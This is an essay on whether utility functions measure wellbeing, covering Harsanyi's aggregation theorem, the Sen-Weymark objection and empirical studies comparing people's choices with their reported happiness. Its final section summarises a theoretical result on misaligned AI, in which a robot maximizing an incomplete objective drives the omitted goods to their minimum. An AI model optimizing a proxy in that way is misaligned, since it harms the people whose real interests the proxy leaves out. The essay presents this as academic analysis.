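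The hypothesis is named after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that people should maximize their expected wellbeing rather than their expected wealth. This was an improvement because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but the rule is still demanding. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) repeat Broome's own doubt about playing double-or-quits with one's wellbeing. On the hypothesis, an even chance of doubling a person's wellbeing or losing it all is just as good for her as keeping what she has. If the chance of winning is 51 percent, she ought to play, and if she wins, she ought to play again. Ten rounds would raise her expected wellbeing by about 22 percent but leave her with only about a one in 840 chance of having any.

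She also has only one life, so if she takes the coin toss she will get either 100 or 0, not the average of 50 that she is supposedly foolish to turn down.

The average is easier to care about when there are many people. If a million women like her each had a separate coin toss, they would end up with about 50 million units of wellbeing in total instead of 36 million. But about half a million of them would have nothing, and all million women would have preferred the sure 36. *Welfare and Autonomy under Risk* presents this sort of conflict as a general problem for anyone who judges policies only by people's wellbeing. Under plausible assumptions, such a person will sometimes go against what everyone prefers, even if everyone is fully rational and wants only to maximize their own wellbeing.

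When one woman is making one choice, it seems right to respect her caution, because it is her life and she is not wrong about anything that might happen in it. But a planner who defers to her for this reason is no longer maximizing her expected wellbeing, and he shouldn't describe her utility numbers as amounts of wellbeing.

### One utility function, four explanations

The example stipulates how much wellbeing each outcome contains. A real maximizer would have to work this out, and could not do so from her utility function alone. Suppose her utility from having x thousand dollars is √x. She then prefers a sure $36,000 to an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. This may be because she is cautious about risking her wellbeing, or because the first $36,000 adds more to her wellbeing than the remaining $64,000 would.

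Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that utility is a hybrid of two things: a person's wellbeing and her attitude to risk in wellbeing. He describes four combinations that produce the same utility curve for money. With some simple formulas for wellbeing filled in, they look like this:

| What an extra dollar does for her | Attitude to risk in wellbeing | Wellbeing from x | Wellbeing from sure $36,000 | Expected wellbeing from the coin toss |
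|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Cautious | x | 36 | 50 |
| Less as she gets richer | Neutral | √x | 6 | 5 |
| Slightly less as she gets richer | Slightly cautious | x^¾ | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| More as she gets richer | Very cautious | x² | 1,296 | 5,000 |

She would make the same choices among all gambles for money in every row. But the sure $36,000 gives her the most expected wellbeing only if she is neutral about risk in wellbeing. In the other rows, the perfect maximizer gives up expected wellbeing whenever it does what she prefers.

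### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi saw no need for this distinction. He attributed caution about money to money's diminishing effect on wellbeing, and held that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, suitably scaled, is wellbeing. Bentham had told his readers to add up the good that an act does to each person, but neither he nor Mill had given much of a reason for adding. Harsanyi thought he could use von Neumann-Morgenstern utility to provide one.

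Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 supplies one. It has three premises, here in the form that philosophers now usually give them:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.)

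The conclusion is that a utility function U for the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x), with every weight a positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs hardly any mathematics. Ann would like an apple and Bob would like a strawberry. Compare two ways of using a coin. In one, both of them get their fruit on heads and neither does on tails. In the other, only Ann gets hers on heads and only Bob gets his on tails. Either way Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the two arrangements are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking follows expected utility,

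½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(Ann only) + ½U(Bob only).

Setting U(neither) to 0 gives U(both) = U(Ann only) + U(Bob only). When Bob's situation stays the same, the Pareto principle also makes the overall ranking agree with Ann's, so U(Ann only) is Ann's utility multiplied by some constant. The same goes for Bob. The addition follows from the probabilities and doesn't have to be assumed.

Critics have disputed the premises, particularly the Pareto principle for risky prospects. But the longest-running dispute is about what the theorem would show if all the premises were true.

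### The Sen-Weymark objection

Sen replied that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but Harsanyi added up numbers that represent rankings of gambles, and nothing in his premises connects those numbers to wellbeing.

Total utility and total wellbeing can rank outcomes differently. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of her wellbeing, and compare an outcome in which two people have 50 units of wellbeing each with one in which the first has 100 and the other has 0. Total wellbeing is 100 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but total utility is about 14.1 in the equal outcome and 10 in the unequal one. Adding up these utilities amounts to prioritarianism, the view that a gain in wellbeing matters more the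 worse off the person who gets it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that Sen was right that Harsanyi also needs utility to be a linear function of wellbeing, as it would be if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true.

The economist John Weymark sharpened the objection in 1991. Expected utility theory starts from a ranking, and many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. For example, if we replace each person's utility u with e^u, multiplying the new numbers ranks outcomes the same way as adding the old ones, since e^u₁ × e^u₂ = e^(u₁+u₂). So Harsanyi's conclusion takes the form of a sum partly because of the numbers he chose to represent each ranking.

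Defenders answered that some numbers are more natural than others. Broome compares a gamble to a pair of scales. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as a sure apple, then a banana and a coconut in one pan balance two apples in the other. The step up from coconut to apple must then be as big as the step from apple to banana. But for the woman in the example, an even chance of 0 or 100 balances a sure 25, so by this method the step from 0 to 25 is as big as the step from 25 to 100. Anyone who believes in the original amounts will say that this balance depends on her caution as well as on the amounts of wellbeing.

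In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that replies of this kind, from Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse, had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he did not think it gave a compelling ethical reason to treat utilities as amounts of wellbeing. He argued that another of Broome's proposals also relies on how strongly people prefer one thing to another, which the axioms about gambles do not cover.

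### Whether wellbeing has any other scale

Sen's objection baffled Harsanyi, who complained that using people's utilities in every calculation while refusing to call them welfare was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation." In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) argues that Harsanyi misunderstood the objection but was right not to accept it.

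Greaves imagines a team moving cube-shaped packages through doorways, and someone asking whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. The question has no answer until he says whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. People can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but the ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle what "twice as big" means. Greaves suspects that "wellbeing" was similarly vague before the 1940s. People agreed well enough on which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't fix a scale of amounts. If so, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague word precise and then proved something about it, rather than confusing utility with some other quantity.

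On this view, the example of the sure 36 is flawed because it assumes that the woman's wellbeing in the three outcomes is 0, 36 and 100 before anyone has explained what the numbers mean. If the numbers come from her choices between gambles, they should be 0, 6 and 10. The sure outcome then has an expected wellbeing of 6, compared with 5 for the coin toss, so the maximizer gives up no expected wellbeing by choosing it.

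Greaves thinks a scale of wellbeing has to fit platitudes, such as the claim that $100 does more for someone very poor than for someone well off. She prefers a scale based on gambles to one based on, for example, how fast certain neurons fire, because rankings of gambles reflect how much a change matters to a person's good, and firing rates may not.

Still, other scales do reflect how much things matter. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, including one that health economists use, which compares lengths of time. Suppose that four years in moderate health are as good for a woman as one year in excellent health. If excellent health counts as 100 and a state no better than nothing counts as 0, moderate health is worth 25. But she might also think that a year in moderate health is as good as an even chance of a year in excellent health or a year worth nothing, which makes moderate health worth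 50 by the gambling method. She would then have two sensible measures of how good moderate health is that give different values, so it would be odd to tell her that there is nothing to disagree about.

Broome argues that utilities must match amounts of wellbeing. He applies Harsanyi's theorem to the different times in one person's life instead of to different people. His principle is that how good a prospect is for her depends only on how good it is for her at each time. If that is right, her lifetime utility is a sum of utilities for those times, and comparing years must produce the same scale as comparing gambles. The argument is ingenious, but a cautious person can reject the principle. Suppose that in one arrangement a coin decides whether she has two good years or two bad ones. In another, it decides only which of the two years is good. Each year has an even chance of being good in both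 arrangements, so the principle makes the arrangements equally good for her. Someone who is cautious about her life as a whole will prefer the second, because it guarantees one good year. She would have to give up that caution to accept the principle, so the argument will mostly persuade people who already doubted that such caution was reasonable.

Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi while granting Sen's independent scale of wellbeing. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by adding up people's wellbeing, without considering gambles. Suppose he can extend this ranking to gambles so that it meets Harsanyi's conditions. The sum of wellbeing and the sum of utilities must then rank all certain outcomes the same way. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove, under some technical assumptions, that this is possible only if each person's utility is a linear function of her wellbeing. It fails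 if utility is the square root of wellbeing, because wellbeing levels of 50 and 50 give the same total wellbeing as 100 and 0 but a higher total utility.

So a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises must also accept Bernoulli's hypothesis. This is a substantive reply to the objection that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. But it won't persuade anyone who finds the woman's caution reasonable, because they can reject Bernoulli's hypothesis and conclude that no utilitarian can meet Harsanyi's conditions when people are like her.

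### Separating wellbeing from caution

Dietrich takes Sen's side and tries to do what Sen did not, which is to recover amounts of wellbeing from the same rankings of gambles that economists already use. His main assumption is that a person's attitude to risk in wellbeing stays constant. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units is as good for her as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as a sure 2.4. He proves that her wellbeing W must then have the form

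W = log(ρU + 1)/ρ,

where U is a utility function for her and ρ is her attitude to risk in wellbeing. It is negative if she is cautious and positive if she likes risk. When ρ is 0 the formula reduces to W = U, which is Bernoulli's case.

To find ρ, Dietrich assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. If the person is cautious, her utility approaches a ceiling as her wellbeing rises, and the height of that ceiling determines ρ. If she likes risk, her utility has a floor instead. A last assumption sets the zero and the unit by convention at some reference point, such as the poverty line.

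By Dietrich's method, the woman whose utility for money is √x has a wellbeing that rises with the logarithm of her money. An even chance of $4,000 or $100,000 is as good for her as a sure $36,000, because ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 (with x in thousands of dollars). But on the logarithmic scale, the gamble offers only as much expected wellbeing as a sure $20,000. The method therefore classifies her as fond of risk in wellbeing, even though she is cautious about money. It also gives the same logarithmic formula to everyone whose utility function for money belongs to a widely used family, however cautious they are, and attributes all the differences between them to their attitudes to risk.

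This depends heavily on the assumption about arbitrarily good and bad outcomes. If there is a limit to how bad a life without money can be, the method gives the wrong amounts. The assumption of constancy also excludes some people who seem possible. The woman whose utility is the square root of her wellbeing would accept a sure 25 or more in place of an even chance of 0 or 100. If 100 were added to every outcome, constancy would require her to accept 125, but she would want about 146. By Dietrich's assumptions, then, those numbers can't be her wellbeing. Dietrich admits that other assumptions are possible and offers the method as a proof of concept. It shows that a ranking of gambles need not lead to Harsanyi's measure. But a maximizer would need some basis other than her choices for the assumptions, since her choices fit all four explanations equally well.

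### Gains to one person and losses to another

If the maximizer acts for one person and knows what each action will lead to, it doesn't matter whether the numbers measure amounts of wellbeing. Wellbeing and its square root rank outcomes identically, so maximizing either leads to the same choice. The two scales can lead to different choices only under risk, and in those cases the person can at least say which prospect she prefers.

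When a choice affects two people, the amounts matter even if nothing is uncertain. Suppose Ann is cautious and her utility is √w, while Bob is neutral about risk and his is w/10. Both functions run from 0 to 10 as wellbeing, w, runs from 0 to 100. Ann and Bob are both ill, with a wellbeing of 0, and there is one dose of medicine, which would raise Ann to 25 or Bob to 40. A maximizer of total utility gives it to Ann, because her utility would rise by 5 and Bob's by only 4. If they both started at 64, and the dose would raise Ann to 100 or Bob to 89, the maximizer would give it to Bob, although Ann would gain more wellbeing. Their attitudes to risk determine who gets the medicine, even though neither of them faces any risk. Dietrich objects that people's attitudes to risk should be irrelevant to choices that involve none.

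Greaves could answer that there is no separate fact about who would gain more. But she accepts that the theorem yields only a weighted sum, and someone still has to choose the weights. Doubling all of Bob's numbers wouldn't change any of his choices, but it would give him the first dose.

Even if everyone is equally cautious, the choice of scale affects how much priority the badly off receive. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, raising one person's wellbeing from 0 to 16 counts for more than raising another's from 49 to 100, because the first adds 4 to utility and the second adds 3. Many people would welcome this priority for the worse-off person, but Harsanyi did not want to give it, and Dietrich remarks on the irony that this dedicated utilitarian was effectively a prioritarian. It is also strange for the amount of priority to depend on how people feel about gambling with their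 own lives rather than on anyone's view of what is fair.

Adding up wellbeing directly would avoid all this, but then the maximizer would toss the coins that a million women didn't want. Dietrich suggests a compromise, "risk-impartial utilitarianism," which ranks riskless outcomes by total wellbeing and applies the average of people's own risk attitudes when that total is uncertain. Harsanyi's theorem implies that this rule, too, must sometimes break the Pareto principle unless everyone is neutral about risk in wellbeing. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) contains a different proposal, that anyone who acts for society should be more cautious about risk than people are in their own affairs. One of Harsanyi's axioms rules that out by requiring the two attitudes to be the same.

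The difficulty also remains if we give up the idea that only wellbeing counts. According to *Welfare and Autonomy under Risk*, theories that reject this idea either fail to respect the value of wellbeing in some important way or give some people's wellbeing more weight than others' because of their attitudes to risk, even when, as with the medicine, there is no risk.

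## Measured gaps between choice and wellbeing

A person may not choose what is best for her, even when the choice involves no risk and affects nobody else. How often this happens is partly an empirical question. Economists and psychologists can't observe wellbeing, so they compare people's choices with their answers to questions, usually about how happy or satisfied they are or expect to be. Economists call these answers subjective wellbeing.

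### More pay or more sleep

Suppose one job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. Another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that allow only about six. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which job would give them a happier life and which one they would choose. They put this and similar questions to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 Cornell students.

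Most people gave the same answer to both questions. On average, the option they would choose was also the one they expected to be happier or more satisfied with 83 percent of the time. The remaining answers were lopsided, however. In Denver, 12 percent of the patients expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the higher pay, and only 1 percent did the reverse. The students showed a similar pattern in several other decisions (these percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness):

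| Option chosen | Option turned down | Expected to be happier with the option they turned down | Made the opposite trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | More sleep | 23% | 1% |
| Practical career | Following a passion | 35% | 3% |
| Highly selective college | More fun and social college | 22% | 3% |
| Saving the airfare | Thanksgiving at home | 12% | 5% |
| Orange | Apple | 3% | 2% |

The choice of fruit was a check on the method. Little besides enjoyment depends on it, so what people said they would choose ought to match what they expected to make them happier, and it nearly always did. The two answers matched least often in scenarios that the researchers had modeled on decisions students listed as important. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose that option than to expect it to make them happier.

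The size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. Someone asked both which option she would choose and which would make her happier may think she is supposed to give different answers. When separate groups answered one question each, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. Asking about only one version of a trade-off can also miss people who would give conflicting answers about another version. Some Denver patients compared a career that would leave a legacy with an easier one at three different incomes. On average, 12 percent gave conflicting answers at any one income, but 22 percent did so at one or more of the three.

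### Real decisions

People may not do what they tell a survey they would do. Benjamin and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, studied a real decision that people make once, after months of thought and plenty of advice. American medical graduates train in a hospital residency for three to seven years. Students and programs rank each other, and an algorithm matches them in a way that gives almost every student a reason to rank honestly. The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they submitted their rankings, before they knew where they were going. Each student rated her top four programs from 1 to 100 on expected happiness, prestige, and other features.

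In 21 percent of the comparisons between two programs, the student expected to be less happy at the one she had ranked higher. The figure was 18 percent for life satisfaction, and 17 percent when she placed her future self on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Prestige explains part of this gap. If two programs were alike in every other way the researchers measured, the student had a 62 percent chance of choosing the one with a 20-point lead in prestige, but that lead didn't affect where she expected to be happier. Her partner's opinion also mattered much more to her choice than to her expected happiness, while her social life mattered more to her expected happiness.

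The students might have been accepting a few hard years for a better career later. To check, the researchers asked the students how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers, and after retirement. They combined these answers with expected happiness during the residency, using whatever weights best predicted the students' choices. Adding the later periods didn't help much. When the combined measure favored one of two programs, the student preferred that program 69 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for happiness during the residency alone.

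The weights fall steeply with time, as if a student valued happiness about 9 percent less for every year she had to wait for it. At that rate, a happy year at 57 counts for about 6 percent as much as a happy year at 27. A maximizer that inferred this from her choices would trade away most of her happiness in later life for a little more now. But the combined measure explained only 17 percent of the variation in each student's ranking, so the discount rate is little more than a rough guess.

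Akay, Bargain and Jara (2017), in *Back to Bentham, Should We?*, found much closer agreement between choices and satisfaction in decisions about working hours. They used 5,501 yearly observations of single adults in a British survey from 1996 to 2005. They made two estimates of how much income people would give up for more free time, one from the hours people actually worked and the other from their reported satisfaction. On average the two estimates were very similar. Most people worked about as much as they would have if they had been maximizing their satisfaction. But men, Londoners and more educated people gave less weight to leisure when choosing their hours than their reported satisfaction implied.

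This is good evidence against the idea that people are very bad at running their lives, but it is a narrower test than the residency study. Akay and colleagues used only the part of life satisfaction associated with satisfaction with income and leisure, so they were unlikely to detect a gap caused by prestige or a partner's wishes. Someone who works more than suits her may also have an employer who offers no shorter week, in which case her hours don't reveal her preference either.

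### Mistakes, or something besides happiness

A student who chooses the practical career over the one she expects to enjoy may be failing to do what is best for her. Benjamin and colleagues describe an explanation of this kind, favored by the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his co-authors, that people making decisions give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that seem rational to care about, especially things they can count, such as pay.

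Or she may have chosen well, because a good life contains more than happiness. The students mostly took this view. Only 7 percent said any conflict between their two answers was a mistake, although 23 percent thought they would regret such a choice. Weakness of will doesn't explain the pattern either. The researchers also asked many respondents what they would *want* themselves to choose. Their answer differed from what they would choose in 28 percent of cases, but considerations besides happiness still helped to predict what they would want to choose.

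The students had also rated each option on eleven other things, such as health, romance and social status. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices. It explained 38 percent of the variation on its own, and adding the other eleven ratings raised this only to 41 percent. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status accounted for most of that increase. But for the choice between a passion and a practical career, happiness explained just 24 percent, and adding the other ratings raised this to 37 percent.

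One of the pilot questions makes the second reading hard to dismiss. The researchers asked students to compare a world where women had gained their present political and economic freedoms with one where they hadn't. Significantly more students chose the freedoms while expecting to be less happy with them than did the reverse. It would be odd to call this choice a mistake. Anyone who thinks liberty is good for people in itself, as some objective list theorists do, would say these students chose the better life for themselves.

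But some of what people choose over their own happiness may be good for somebody else. This matters for the largest of these surveys, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). On the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, 3,358 people passed its quality checks, and its main estimates are based on the 896 of them who went on to answer questions about all 126 "aspects" of wellbeing. Each person first rated aspects of her life, such as her physical health or how happy she felt, from 0 to 100. She then chose between small changes, such as a 4-point rise in her family's happiness or a 5-point rise in her sense of purpose.

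The model behind the estimates is simple. If M is the value of one more point of an aspect and Δw is the number of points on offer, a person prefers the change in aspect j to the change in aspect k when

M_j × Δw_j > M_k × Δw_k,

allowing for some error in her answers. More than half a million such choices gave a value of M for each aspect. The researchers set the average at 1 (the geometric mean, to be exact). Life satisfaction came out at about 2. Children's health, judged only by parents, came out at about 67. By these figures a typical parent would rather have one more point of her children's health than eight more points of her own life satisfaction, since 67 × 1 is far more than 2 × 8.

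Children's health was an outlier, but family, financial security and health all ranked well above the respondent's own happiness. Having a high income compared with other people was near the bottom. This ranking may reflect what people think they ought to say. The researchers asked respondents which aspects someone might be embarrassed to want. These judgments accounted for only 15 percent of the differences between aspects, and correcting for them left the order mostly unchanged. Respondents were not a representative sample of Americans, but *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), which reported an earlier survey, also found that people gave high weight to family, health and security, as well as to values and freedoms.

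The questions show what people would choose, so they don't establish that a parent's wellbeing consists mostly of her children's health. The father who died to pay his sons' college fees would presumably have put his sons first too. A high M may also reflect what a person is short of, since financial security is worth more to someone who has little of it, and the estimates describe only small changes from each person's current situation. The survey does establish that a maximizer of these people's utility would often give up some of their own happiness, and that they would want it to.

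### Remembered pain and predicted happiness

So far, happiness has meant what people say when they look at their lives as a whole, or imagine them. Kahneman's experienced utility is closer to Bentham's idea. If u(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at moment t, then the experienced utility of an episode is the sum over all its moments,

U = ∫ u(t) dt.

By this measure, adding more pain to a painful episode always makes it worse. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people choose accordingly. In one trial, each participant held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, the participant did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but noticeably less so for most people. When participants later chose which trial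 to repeat, about seven in ten picked the longer one.

Suppose the pain was 8 on some scale at 14 °C, and averaged 7 during the extra half minute, ending at 6. The short trial then contained 8 × 60 = 480 units of pain and the long one 480 + 7 × 30 = 690. But if people judge an episode by the average of its worst moment and its last, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7. This "peak-end rule" explains why someone would choose to be in pain for longer. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found that the effect of peaks and endings was large and robust, and stronger than the effect of duration. But Back (2025) found that it depended on whether a question asked for a global judgment or something more specific, and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week.

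A maximizer that learned from the participants' choices would give them the extra 30 seconds. They seem to be clearly choosing what is worse for them. The best defense of their choice is that it left them with a less unpleasant memory, which can last much longer than half a minute. That would be a good reason to lengthen a frightening medical procedure if doing so made the patient less afraid of coming back. It is a weak reason in a laboratory, because few participants will spend much time remembering the cold water.

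People also mispredict how happy they will be. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2003) studied college students who were about to be assigned to dormitories by lottery. The students expected to be much happer in the desirable buildings than in the undesirable ones. A year later, students in both kinds of building were about equally happy. They had given too much weight to the buildings and too little to the people they would live with.

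Such errors may be smaller than they look. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when people predict how an event will make them feel, they often predict their feelings *about* the event, while researchers later ask how they feel in general. A student may be as disappointed with her room as she expected but not be thinking of it when asked how her life is going. This can explain some of the exaggeration, though probably not why students overlooked their roommates when making predictions.

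In the residency study, medical students gave their social lives less weight in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. If they underestimated how much company would matter to them, as the college students in the dormitory study did, their choices were further from what would make them happy than their predictions suggest. Benjamin and colleagues point this out themselves, and find it hard to think of a reason why prediction errors would happen to cancel the gap they found.

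### Wanting without liking

Someone who misremembers or mispredicts still chooses what she thinks she will like, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting and liking can change independently. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these expressions to measure liking. He and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, but they licked their lips just as much as before when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

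Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs make the brain's wanting system oversensitive to anything associated with the drug. The sight of a syringe or a familiar bar can then set off a strong craving even if the drug has become less pleasant. Similarly, some people with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively when they take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors, and often stop when a doctor reduces the dose.

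If this is what happened to Mollie, the number of hours she played is a poor guide to how much she enjoyed them. A maximizer that fitted a utility function to her choices would treat how strongly she was drawn to play as the size of the benefit. For a hedonist, that is an error. Heathwood's theory has more trouble calling it one, because a craving seems to be a genuine attraction even when its object brings no pleasure, and his example of the man resisting cigarettes depends on counting it as a genuine attraction. Heathwood could say that satisfying an unwelcome craving does a person some good, but that the desires it frustrates outweigh it. That would fit many addicts' lives, but it would make the craving itself a source of benefit.

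The rat experiments are limited evidence about Mollie, because licking one's lips is a reaction to a taste and there is no equally direct sign of whether someone likes the machine zone. Berridge's "wanting" is a response to cues and can conflict with what a person prefers all things considered. His research is therefore a stronger objection to maximizing what people choose than to maximizing what they prefer.

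### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can test these ideas on a large scale by paying people to stop using social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to stay off the site for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

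Those who left Facebook had about an hour more each day, and they spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They reported slightly higher subjective wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. An economist who took the $100 at face value would have expected them to be worse off. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the people who had stayed, and the price they asked for another four weeks off fell by up to 14 percent.

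That drop suggests they had overestimated how much they would miss it. Yet even after finding out what staying away was like, they still wanted a good deal of money to do it again. They also knew less about the news by the end, and someone can reasonably want to be informed even if the news makes her miserable. Part of the money they asked for may reflect not wanting to leave alone while their friends stay, an effect that an experiment on TikTok and Instagram has since measured.

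Allcott and others published a larger test in 2025, run with more than 35,000 people before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. The benefit seems real but small. These results give little support to the view that social media is ruining most users' lives, or to the view that an hour a day of it must be doing them a lot of good because they freely choose it.

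In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied why people use their phones as much as they do. In an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, they paid some participants to cut back for three weeks. These participants kept using social media less after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit. Others got an app that let them limit their own future use, and they cut their use by about 16 percent on average without being paid to set limits. From a model fitted to both results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use.

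That figure assumes that people's plans for tomorrow are right and that departing from them is a mistake. This is plausible for scrolling, since few people regret having scrolled too little. But it still requires choosing between the person's preferences on Monday and on Tuesday, which Bernheim and Rangel thought nobody could settle by asking her.

A company that runs a feed faces this problem more immediately, because it has to decide what to show next. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Milli and colleagues compared the posts that its engagement-based algorithm chose for each of several hundred users in February 2023 with the posts that user would have seen in reverse chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about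 the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

The researchers also worked out what a third feed would contain if it ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. It had less anger and less hostility toward political opponents, but it also had fewer posts from the other side and might have left people in more of an echo chamber. Whether this feed would be better for a user depends on whether hearing from people she disagrees with is good for her even when she would rather not, and we can't learn that from her clicks or her stated preferences.

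### What the measurements can settle

None of these measures has been shown to be the true one, so a departure from any of them is not necessarily an error. People may not even interpret a question about happiness the way the researcher intends. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues, 2021) notes that economists who use such answers make different assumptions about what the answers cover. A woman who rates her life at 7 out of 10 might be thinking of this month or of her whole life, and of herself alone or of her family. If she includes her family, a planner who adds up everyone's answers will count her children's wellbeing twice.

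Combining the measures doesn't avoid the difficulty. Benjamin and colleagues suggest building an index of wellbeing that includes happiness, purpose, health and the rest, each weighted as it is in people's choices. This would be better than an index of happiness alone for anyone who thinks purpose matters. But because the weights come from choices, the index can't be used to show that people choose prestige too often, and by its measure the medical students would have ranked their programs about right.

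The measures are more useful when they agree. If a woman chooses a job, expects to be happier in it, and is happier in it five years later, she is better off according to most theories of wellbeing, and it matters less which theory is true. The measures probably agree in most cases, judging by the evidence from Denver, Cornell and Britain. They could still all be wrong about the same person, as they might be about a housewife who has never wanted an education and says she is content.

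When the measures disagree, some cases are easier to settle than others. Few theories of wellbeing imply that another 30 seconds of cold water is good for a person, so the people who chose it were almost certainly mistaken, and a maximizer that cared about them would overrule them. The case is less clear for the 35 percent of students who would take the practical career over the one they expected to enjoy. A hedonist would overrule them too, at least if their predictions are accurate, but someone who thinks that purpose or achievement makes a life better would want to know what they hoped to do with the career.

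## What happens when an imperfect match with wellbeing is maximized

In the surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, people's choices matched their expected happiness or satisfaction 83 percent of the time. The surveys asked about ordinary options, such as more sleep or a better-paid job. A maximizer looks for the option with the highest utility of all, which may be nothing like the options in the surveys, so a utility function that agrees with wellbeing this often may still not be good enough to give to a maximizer.

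Suppose a woman has 100 units of time and energy. If she puts x into work and y into friendships, her wellbeing is √x + √y. But she cares only about her work, so her true utility is x, and out of any set of lives, she would pick the one with the most x. She currently puts 16 units into work and 36 into friendships, and wastes the other 48 on commuting and paperwork. Her wellbeing is 4 + 6 = 10.

A maximizer of her utility starts by putting the wasted units into her work. By the time x reaches 64, her wellbeing has risen to 8 + 6 = 14. Anyone who kept records up to this point would see her wellbeing rise whenever her utility did. But no wasted units are left, so any further gain in utility has to come from taking time away from her friends. At (96, 4) her wellbeing is down to 11.8, and at the perfect maximum, (100, 0), it is back to 10. Nearly half of the loss comes from moving the last 4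 units, because time with friends is worth most to her when she has hardly any.

### Goods the function leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model a designer who gives a robot an incomplete list of what she wants, much as King Midas asked for gold and forgot about food. But their proof doesn't depend on her wanting the things she left out, so it also holds if the robot maximizes a person's true utility function and that function omits something good for her that she doesn't care about.

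In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and U(s) is how good that state is for her. The robot's function mentions only some of the attributes. They assume that:

- U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits what is possible, and more of any attribute uses up more of what the constraint allows.
- The robot's function rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.

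If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still raise a mentioned attribute by lowering an unmentioned one.

Their main theorem is that U eventually falls below any level u, however low, if two more conditions hold. The first is that, for every u, the possible states in which U is at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns guarantee this if the attributes contribute separately to both U and C, and each extra unit of an attribute always adds at least some minimum amount to C. The second condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to bring U below u. In the example, friendships can't go below 0, so wellbeing stops falling at 10. If her wellbeing were log x + log y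 instead, it would fall without limit as y approached 0.

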